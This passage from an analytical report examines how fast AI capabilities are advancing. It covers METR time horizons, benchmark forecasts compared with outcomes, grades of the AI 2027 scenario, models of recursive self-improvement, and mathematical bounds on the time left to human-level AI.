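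The doubling time depends on the period measured. It was about seven months over 2019–2025, but *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Ho and colleagues note that an earlier METR analysis had already found a possible change from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times, which is close to their own figure. The two series cover largely the same models but use different tests, so their agreement makes it less likely that the break is a quirk of one set of tests.

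The 89-day doubling time probably overstates the lasting change. Doubling every 131 days gives 8.4 doublings over the three years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, while doubling every 89 days gives 8.2 over the last two of those years alone. Together, these figures would leave only 0.2 doublings for 2023, although slopes fitted to scattered points are not exact averages.

The capability scale shows a similar lull. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored only 0.17 units higher. At the overall trend of 0.55 units a year, the gain would have been more than 0.6. A trend that starts at the end of a lull looks steep because it includes the catching up. This lull also lowers the slope before Ho and colleagues' break, which may be why adding older data reduced their estimate of the acceleration.

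Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days but much shorter than seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best systems reliably. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, its estimated 50% horizon depends on a few very long tasks, and small changes to those tasks can change the estimate a lot. A new acceleration is therefore hardest to detect among the newest models, where one would look for it first.

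Smaller errors matter less when progress is measured in doublings. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling. If the correction lowered the latest values by the full 20% and left the earliest unchanged, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

The 80% horizon is much shorter, so the tasks can measure it for longer. It was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and members of the public to predict the horizon at the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. By this report's arithmetic, those answers imply a doubling every seven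 to eight months, close to the rate over 2019–2025. A doubling every four months would give more than six hours. Most forecasters therefore expected slower growth than the recent measurements imply.

Both series also leave out much of AI research. METR's tasks come from software, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Acceleration in either series is weak evidence about areas such as robotics, which some ESPAI participants had in mind when they answered.

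### The same growth on two scales

Steady exponential growth counts as acceleration on a linear scale but as constant progress on a logarithmic scale. The table shows a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Months | Time horizon | Hours gained since the previous row | Doublings gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
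| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |

In a field that grows exponentially, a researcher who thinks in hours would report more progress in the second half of the year, while one who thinks in doublings would report the same amount in both halves. Surveys have repeatedly found majorities for "the second half", which is what one would expect if many participants think in something like hours and their areas have grown exponentially all along.

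When Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, each extra unit of capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. A linear rise in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Their slope before April 2024 translates into a time horizon that doubles every 6.4 months, and their slope afterwards into one that doubles every 3.3 months.

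The change of slope in 2024 is a stronger kind of acceleration than the one in the table. Before 2024, the horizon already grew by more minutes each year, although capability rose in a straight line. In 2024 the doubling time fell, so progress sped up on both scales.

This does not make the capability scale the correct one. Replacing every capability C with e^C and adjusting the S-shaped curve to compensate would leave the predicted scores unchanged, but the straight line would bend upwards. Benchmark scores can rank models and show how far apart they are under a chosen formula, but they can't show that a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 2 to 3.

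### A jump, a faster rate or a rising rate

Once a series has sped up, the forecast depends on what kind of change occurred. A single advance may raise performance without changing the later rate of progress, the rate may rise once and stay at the new level, or it may keep rising. The table gives this report's calculation for a goal three units above today's best model on Ho and colleagues' scale. Three units is nearly three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

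| What happened in 2024 | Rate from now on (units per year) | Years to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump, now over | 0.352 | 8.5 |
| The rate rose once | 0.689 | 4.4 |
| The rate rose and keeps rising | 0.689 today, doubling every 3 years | 3.0 |

A one-time jump, a single rise in the rate of progress, and a rate that keeps rising can all look the same shortly after the change. If two straight lines are fitted to a series with one jump, the second can come out steeper because the fit can't represent the jump any other way. Only later data can separate the three cases. After a jump, the series returns to its old slope. After a single rise in the rate, it follows a steeper straight line, and if the rate keeps rising, it curves upwards.

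The ECI now covers more than two years since the break in its trend in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, reports that the best score grew about 15 points a year after the break, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. If the score had only made a single jump, its growth would have returned to the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, so the figures fit a growth rate that rose once and stayed higher.

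Comparing individual models can suggest renewed acceleration, but this is weak evidence because each rate depends on only two scores. The best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is about 12 points a year for the first step and 16 for the second. One unusually strong or weak model at either end of a step can produce a difference of that size.

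The likely cause of the speed-up doesn't show which path AI is on. If reasoning models caused most of it, the rate of progress could fall back once developers have exhausted the gains from that technique. The rate would be more likely to keep rising if AI systems took over a growing share of AI research.

A moderate continuing acceleration would also be hard to detect so far. Epoch's two estimates cover overlapping periods whose midpoints are about seven months apart. If the rate were doubling every three years, the later estimate should be about 17 points a year instead of 14. That three-point gap is about a fifth of the rate, and the 95% confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' overall trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, also extends about a fifth on either side of its midpoint.

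## How have extrapolations of AI progress turned out?

Extrapolations of AI progress have erred in both directions. Forecasts of test scores have more often been too low than too high, while forecasts of particular milestones have often been too early. Hanson's forecasts span centuries, so it is too soon to check them, but in language, one of the areas he covered, progress since his survey looks much faster than a constant rate would predict.

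### Language since Hanson asked about it

Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had moved toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. The answers for language included 20% from Claire Cardie in 2013 and 10% from Henry Kautz in 2016. At a constant rate, the field would have reached about 33% by 2026 on Cardie's estimate and 15% on Kautz's.

Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. By mid-2024 the best ones successfully completed most of the 90-minute office tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study. Writing remains a weakness, and in late November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still called AI systems "remarkably bad" at it in *AI #196*.

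Hanson's list ends in 2017 and has no newer estimate for language. Any new estimate would depend on how much weight the judge gives to good prose. But even a cautious estimate of 50% today would mean that the field has moved 2.3 times as fast since 2013 as in the twenty years Cardie assessed, and eight times as fast since 2016 as in the twenty years Kautz assessed.

Kautz had also told Hanson that progress in language had noticeably accelerated over the previous five years. If the rate had been doubling every five years and continued to do so, his figure of 10% in 2016 would have become 42% by 2026 and would reach 100% in 2032, rather than in 2196 as it would at a constant rate.

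### Test scores that rose faster than expected

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and its corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

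Suppose GPT-4 would have scored zero in March 2023. Anyone who treated that first 5%, reached 28 months later, as fractional progress would have expected the remaining 95% to take another 44 years.

Scores can rise this steeply without capability accelerating. Under the S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues use, when capability improves steadily, scores rise slowly through the first few per cent and then quickly through the middle. If steady improvement had taken a series of models from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, they would have passed 50% after about six. A researcher who judges an area by the share of its problems that AI can solve will therefore report a small fraction until shortly before AI can solve nearly all of them.

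Experts' forecasts for a programming test were also low. In late 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and others, forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, a gain of about five points a year after 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

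GPT-5.2 achieved this score on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The set changes over time, so later scores may be lower, but the institute will still count at least 33% as the outcome. The set was also small. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems. That is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%, so this result alone is weak evidence that the experts misjudged the pace. But in an earlier study, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests, including QuALITY, which measures understanding of long texts.

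People who expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Test | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
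| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (all tiers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The participants' explanations suggest that extrapolation helped. On RE-Bench, participants who forecast a score between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than the others, and the outcome fell in that range. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks the forecasts were too low partly because people reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating the existing trend. However, some RE-Bench forecasts exceeded the highest score Epoch AI considers possible, about 1.8.

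The same survey participants expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many participants had also assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even an exponential extrapolation gives too low a figure if it assumes a constant growth rate and the rate rises.

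A growth rate measured on one task can also mislead when it is applied to others. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would transform the world, based partly on how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient. She assumed 30% a year, mainly on the basis of one paper about image recognition. Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already made the easy gains on the old image task, while much harder tasks still had a lot of room for improvement.

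### Forecasts that came too early

Researchers' predicted dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks have moved later since the 2016 ESPAI. Grace and colleagues found the same for three of four occupations (surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson), while the date for automating AI researchers moved earlier. If researchers thought a task was five years away in both 2016 and 2022, its predicted date moved from 2021 to 2027, so these shifts suggest that many of the 2016 forecasts were too early.

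A change in forecasts doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, because the later one may be mistaken. The later survey kept every task from 2016, whether or not Grace and colleagues thought AI could already do it. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year. Participants who didn't know what those labs could do may have given future dates for tasks that AI could already do.

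Some public predictions failed more clearly. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It also lists Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. No such model solved any of these famous open questions in mathematics, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

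*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof stands, McLau's prediction was about a year too early, and the median expert gave a 40% chance that this wouldn't happen by 2040 when it was only a year away.

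In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI progress speeds up at a growing rate as AI systems take over more of AI research. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The project grades the scenario by comparing how fast each measure has moved in reality with how fast it moved in the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

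The project's figure of 58–66% comes from averaging within categories first. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. The largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

Two other results depend heavily on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The scenario also scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mostly because the team lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, according to a reply by one of the scenario's creators at Second Thoughts.

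By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's, with 75% as a working figure. The team had dropped some of the oldest predictions from the comparison, so not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress. The team also listed misses mostly unrelated to the speed of research, such as the scenario's expectation that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would still accelerate, but every interval would be a third longer, so two years of the scenario would take two years and eight months.

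In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, as saying that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of their scenario. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

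This is compatible with the August grade, which averages many measures, including revenue and public opinion. It is harder to reconcile with forecasts of little speed-up in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change of mind, from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress.

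METR's factor is uncertain. Much of the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz says one can still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, which would fit the steady growth in Epoch AI's own index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

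### An S-curve that levelled off too early

Some researchers expected progress to slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and fitted an S-curve:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

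Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The parameters δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The curve climbs fastest at its midpoint, where h is half of γ. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, so by their fit the slowdown had already begun.

The published S-curve has no stated ceiling, but two of METR's measurements are enough to estimate it. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives 41 minutes for o1, from December 2024, and 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data. An S-curve through both points with its midpoint on 6 June 2025 reaches about 109 minutes on that date, and its ceiling is twice that, or about 3.6 hours. The published curve typically misses the data by about five minutes, and shifting both points by that much changes the ceiling by about ten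 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had passed this ceiling before the paper appeared. On its old tasks, METR measured the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The measurement was imprecise. Its upper limit was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

METR then changed its set of tasks, so comparing later values with the S-curve requires an adjustment. The S-curve puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 136 minutes on the old tasks, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts it at 214 minutes on the new ones. Raising the curve's ceiling in the same proportion makes it 5.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 is just below that on the new tasks, at about 5.3 hours. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and METR gives at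 least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's statistical correction, which lowers values by up to 20%, would still leave both well above the ceiling.

The exponential trend that Ge and colleagues disputed was also too slow. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have reached only about seven hours by the spring of 2026, with the same adjustment for the new tasks.

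Ge and colleagues' S-curve was fragile because they fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes. This method gives almost no weight to models from before 2024, whose horizons were only seconds or minutes long, so the last few models largely determine where the curve flattens. Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast.

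Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base model and one for the gains from training models to reason. The product can look exponential for years, as long as a new technique takes off while the previous one is levelling off. They estimated that base abilities passed the midpoint of their curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, followed by a plateau unless another breakthrough arrived.

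METR's tasks are too short to test this on the newest AI models. Its findings at Anthropic show no plateau by October 2026, but the second model is consistent with that if AI-assisted research is itself the next breakthrough. The second model can explain continued growth as easily as a plateau unless there is an independent way to predict when the next technique will arrive.

### What a test score leaves out

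A benchmark score near 100% doesn't mean that a research area is nearly finished. Test designers favour problems whose answers a computer can check, since these are the easiest to score. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which METR built to measure the automation of AI research, has "clean" tasks with good feedback and little happening in parallel. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A model can beat the human baseline on clean tasks like these without being able to do a researcher's job.

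METR similarly warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae. *Research taste*, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but these results also come from tasks with verifiable answers.

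The ESPAI's question about progress is broader than what Tier 4 tests. In mathematics, human-level ability includes finding good questions and building new theories as well as solving set problems. So neither the 5% score of July 2025 nor GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 is a value of f for mathematics.

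## Can bounds still be drawn on the time remaining?

Bounds can still be drawn if the forecaster can say how much slower or faster the field might move than its past average. Constant-rate extrapolation then gives a range of dates instead of a single date. The proof and worked examples below are this report's own calculations.

Let N be the constant-rate estimate of the time remaining, τ(1 − f)/f. If the field's average rate from now until completion is between s and m times its past average, the time remaining is between N/m and N/s.

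To see why, let T be the time remaining. The field has 1 − f still to cover, so its future average rate is (1 − f)/T. Its past average rate was f/τ. The ratio of the future rate to the past rate is N/T, so the assumption amounts to s ≤ N/T ≤ m. Solving for T gives N/m ≤ T ≤ N/s.

N is an upper bound on the time remaining if the rate of progress never falls below its past average (s = 1), and a lower bound if the rate never rises above it (m = 1). For the researcher who reports 10% in 20 years, N is 180 years. If the future rate could be anywhere from half to ten times the past average, the time remaining is between 18 and 360 years.

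The upper bound depends only on the field's average rate of progress, so it still holds if the field stalls for a while and later speeds up enough to compensate. If the field stood still for 20 years and then moved 1.125 times as fast as before, it would still finish in 180 years in total.

With the same s and m, the 2016 survey's median of 40 years becomes a range of 4 to 80 years, or 2020 to 2096. The early end of that range has passed. If the typical area still falls short of human level in 2026, its average rate of progress since 2016 has been less than four times the rate before 2016. This bound applies only to the past ten years, and progress could be faster in the next ten.

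### Career averages and recent rates

In a field that has sped up, today's rate gives a tighter upper bound on the time left than the past average does. If the rate never falls below today's value R, the time left is at most (1 − f)/R, which is less than N whenever R is above the past average. On the path where the rate doubles every ten years, this bound is 97 years instead of 180.

The 97-year bound needs a stronger assumption than the 180-year bound. On that path, today's rate is 1.8 times the career average, so the field would still finish within 180 years if its pace fell by 46% and stayed there, but any lasting drop would make it take longer than 97 years.

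Newer and established researchers' answers differ in the same way. The median time remaining, counted from 2016, was 28 years for people with under ten years in their area and 146 for those with at least twenty. If both groups judged the same areas correctly, 28 years is the better upper bound as long as the recent pace lasts. The 146-year bound holds even if the pace falls to a fifth of what the newer researchers had seen. But if newer researchers overrate recent work, 28 years can be too short even if progress never slows.

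The upper limit on speed also depends on which baseline rate is multiplied. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, ten times the average over a twenty-year career is only 5.4 times today's rate. A forecaster who takes the multiplier m from a study of recent progress and applies it to a twenty-year average will therefore set the earliest date too late.

AI Impacts says its figures from the 2016 survey "may be overestimates" if acceleration continues. In the appendix to the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues argue that the projections "should tend to be overestimates for this area" because most participants had seen acceleration, and they call the 19-year median an overestimate without any condition.

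Past acceleration makes that likely, because a field that has sped up can lose some speed before it falls below its average, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the areas of the 17% of participants who saw faster progress in the first half of their careers never reach human level and are spread evenly through the ranking. The median area overall is then at the 60th percentile of the remaining areas, so acceleration in those areas has to make up that difference before 19 years is an overestimate.

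### When the upper bound fails

The example in the table is a researcher who reports 10% progress in 20 years and so expects to wait at most another 180 years. The last column shows the value of s that would have accounted for each problem.

| What goes wrong | Years actually needed | s |
|---|---|---|
| The area had come 5% of the way, not 10% | 380 | 0.47 |
| The last 10% of the distance goes at a fifth of the old pace | 260 | 0.69 |
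| The goal recedes by 0.1% of the original distance a year | 225 | 0.80 |
| Inputs run short and the pace halves after 20 years | 340 | 0.53 |

Misjudging the fraction of the work already done causes the largest errors here, and it can do so even if the forecaster is right about future speed. A forecaster who can't tell whether the area has come 5% or 20% of the way would estimate 380 or 80 more years at the past rate. Allowing also for future progress at half to ten times that rate widens the range to between 8 and 760 years.

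The final stretch of a problem is most likely to be harder when recent progress came from the easy part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in AI. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that one free only halves the total cost, so progress speeds up for a while, then stalls until someone improves the other process. A researcher who extrapolated during the fast period would use a rate that was about to fall sharply. Xu and Shulman, by contrast, expect the last stretch to go faster than the rest.

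When the goal moves, the gap closes at the field's pace minus the goal's. If the field advances 0.5% a year and the goal recedes 0.1% a year, the gap closes at 0.4% a year. If the goal recedes as fast as the field advances, the field never reaches it.

Even when the bound for each area is sound, the median of those bounds does not bound the time remaining for AI as a whole. In the opening section's example of five researchers, the median of 180 years is an upper bound for only three of the areas, even if progress never slows. It is an upper bound on the time to human-level AI only if those three areas are enough to produce it.

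As Grace and colleagues note, the areas named in the survey presumably don't cover every task. If a necessary task is missing, there is no upper bound on the time remaining, and if a missing method could succeed alone, there is no lower bound.

### How fast could progress become?

The main reason to allow for a large m is that AI systems may do more and more of AI research. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and computing power stay fixed.

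They measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, adjusted for how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If the strength is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, but if it is below 1, the improvements shrink and progress slows unless something else keeps adding to research effort.

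Their calibration uses three numbers:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
- The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
- The effect of one more ECI point on research productivity is unknown, so they calculate the value needed for self-sustaining acceleration, which is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

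Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the real effect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, while Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think even that estimate is very likely too high, because the engineers were rating their own productivity.

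These figures put the strength of the loop at about 0.56. Each unit of progress leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to 0.31 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. If the other inputs kept growing steadily, ECI progress would settle at about 2.3 times the rate it would have without the feedback. This is fairly close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

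Using 2.3 as an upper limit would be risky, though. The same sum gives 10 at a strength of 0.9, which corresponds to about 14% more research productivity per ECI point, and it has no limit at a strength of 1. So m rises from about 2 to 10 as the productivity gain per point goes from 9% to 14%, a difference nobody can yet measure reliably.

The effect also seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose a hundredfold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

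The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so a steady pace does not prove that the feedback loop is weak. In the model, improvements shared between organisations can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single organisation is, so measurements at one company could miss it. Rising research difficulty can later end a period of self-amplification.

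Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from a later point, when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Their work builds on an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which argued that full automation could set off a burst of rapid progress in AI software. Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant and estimate three quantities:

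| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (progress accelerates if above 1) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Remaining gains in software efficiency | 10^6- to 10^16-fold | not stated |

They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Fitting thirty years into one would require a major paradigm change, because software would otherwise run out of room to improve. They distrust their specific numbers, especially those in the last row of the table, which involve a lot of guesswork.

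Because m is an average over all the time remaining, these results, which describe the speed in the best year, can't be used as values of m. The 2023 survey's median was 19 years. If progress kept its old pace for ten years and then became ten times as fast, the remaining nine years' worth would take about 11 months. The whole wait would be about 11 years, which makes m only 1.7. If N is 180, fitting ten years of progress into one would save only nine years. The saving could be larger for Hanson's respondents, since a year of recent progress may be worth several of the years they were describing.

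Forecasters have also considered particular speed-ups. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Participants in the 2023 ESPAI considered an argument that technological progress in general would speed up tenfold within five years, once AI did nearly all research and development. The median participant gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question assumed that HLMI had already arrived, so the result is of little use for estimating progress before then.

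### How slow could it become?

The value of s depends mostly on whether inputs can keep growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, it would grow by a factor of more than two trillion over the 19 years of the 2023 median. That growth could end much earlier if power or capital runs short, or if the economy is too small to pay for it.

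The world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Those runs can outgrow the stock only by using a bigger share of it or running for longer. There is some room to increase the share, since OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs. If OpenAI's research compute grew as fast as the world's stock, raising that 10% to 100% would sustain the past growth rate of training runs for about seven years, but would leave no compute for experiments.

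The size of the slowdown would depend on how much algorithms rely on computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that computing power and software each account for half of recent progress, so s would be 0.5 if computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at its old pace.

But software progress might slow. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms have improved mainly for models trained at large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until T grows. In that case s could fall towards zero.

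Estimates for a partial slowdown differ in a similar way. If the growth rate of computing power halves and software is unaffected, progress runs at 75% of its old pace on one calculation, and at 50% under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues apply to time horizons.

Money and politics could also slow the growth of inputs. AI companies fund much of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years.

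A pause in training lowers the average speed, s, only slightly when the wait is long. If all progress stopped for a year and then resumed at its old pace, a 19-year wait would become 20 years, and s would be 0.95. The halts would have to total 19 years to bring s down to 0.5. A pause lowers the average more during a burst of fast progress. If a one-year halt interrupts a burst that would have packed ten years' worth of progress into one year, the average speed over the resulting two years is five times the old pace instead of ten.

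A war or a lasting ban could stop research for much longer. The ESPAI told participants to assume no major negative disruption to science when forecasting HLMI, so their direct forecasts exclude this risk. A forecaster who wants an upper bound to cover it has to add it separately.

### Ranges from the record of other technologies

A forecaster can derive a range from how irregular past progress has been, instead of choosing s and m by judgement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They forecast later costs from the data available at earlier dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

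Price trends varied widely among the technologies. Coal prices have shown no long-term trend in 150 years, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The cost of nuclear power roughly doubled or tripled, so even an s of zero would have been too optimistic for it.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year's value is the previous year's value plus a constant trend and a random shock:

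y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the trend and n is the shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. Forecast errors therefore grow with the length of the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the trend. Suppose progress towards human-level AI behaved in this way, with yearly shocks of standard deviation K, and a researcher extrapolated τ years of progress over the next N years. Future shocks add NK² to the variance of the error. The estimated trend has a variance of K²/τ, and extending it over N years multiplies that by N². The total is:

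K²(N + N²/τ)

If we substitute τ(1 − f)/f for N, the uncertain trend accounts for exactly 1 − f of this variance. When someone reports 10% progress, 90% of the variance comes from not knowing the true past trend and 10% from future shocks.

The next table assumes that the shocks are normally distributed and as large as the average yearly progress. That size is illustrative, because we can't tell from a researcher's single fraction how much progress varied from year to year.

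| Progress reported | Constant-rate estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 20 years | 180 years | 120 to 330 years |
| 20% in 5 years | 20 years | 10 to 180 years |

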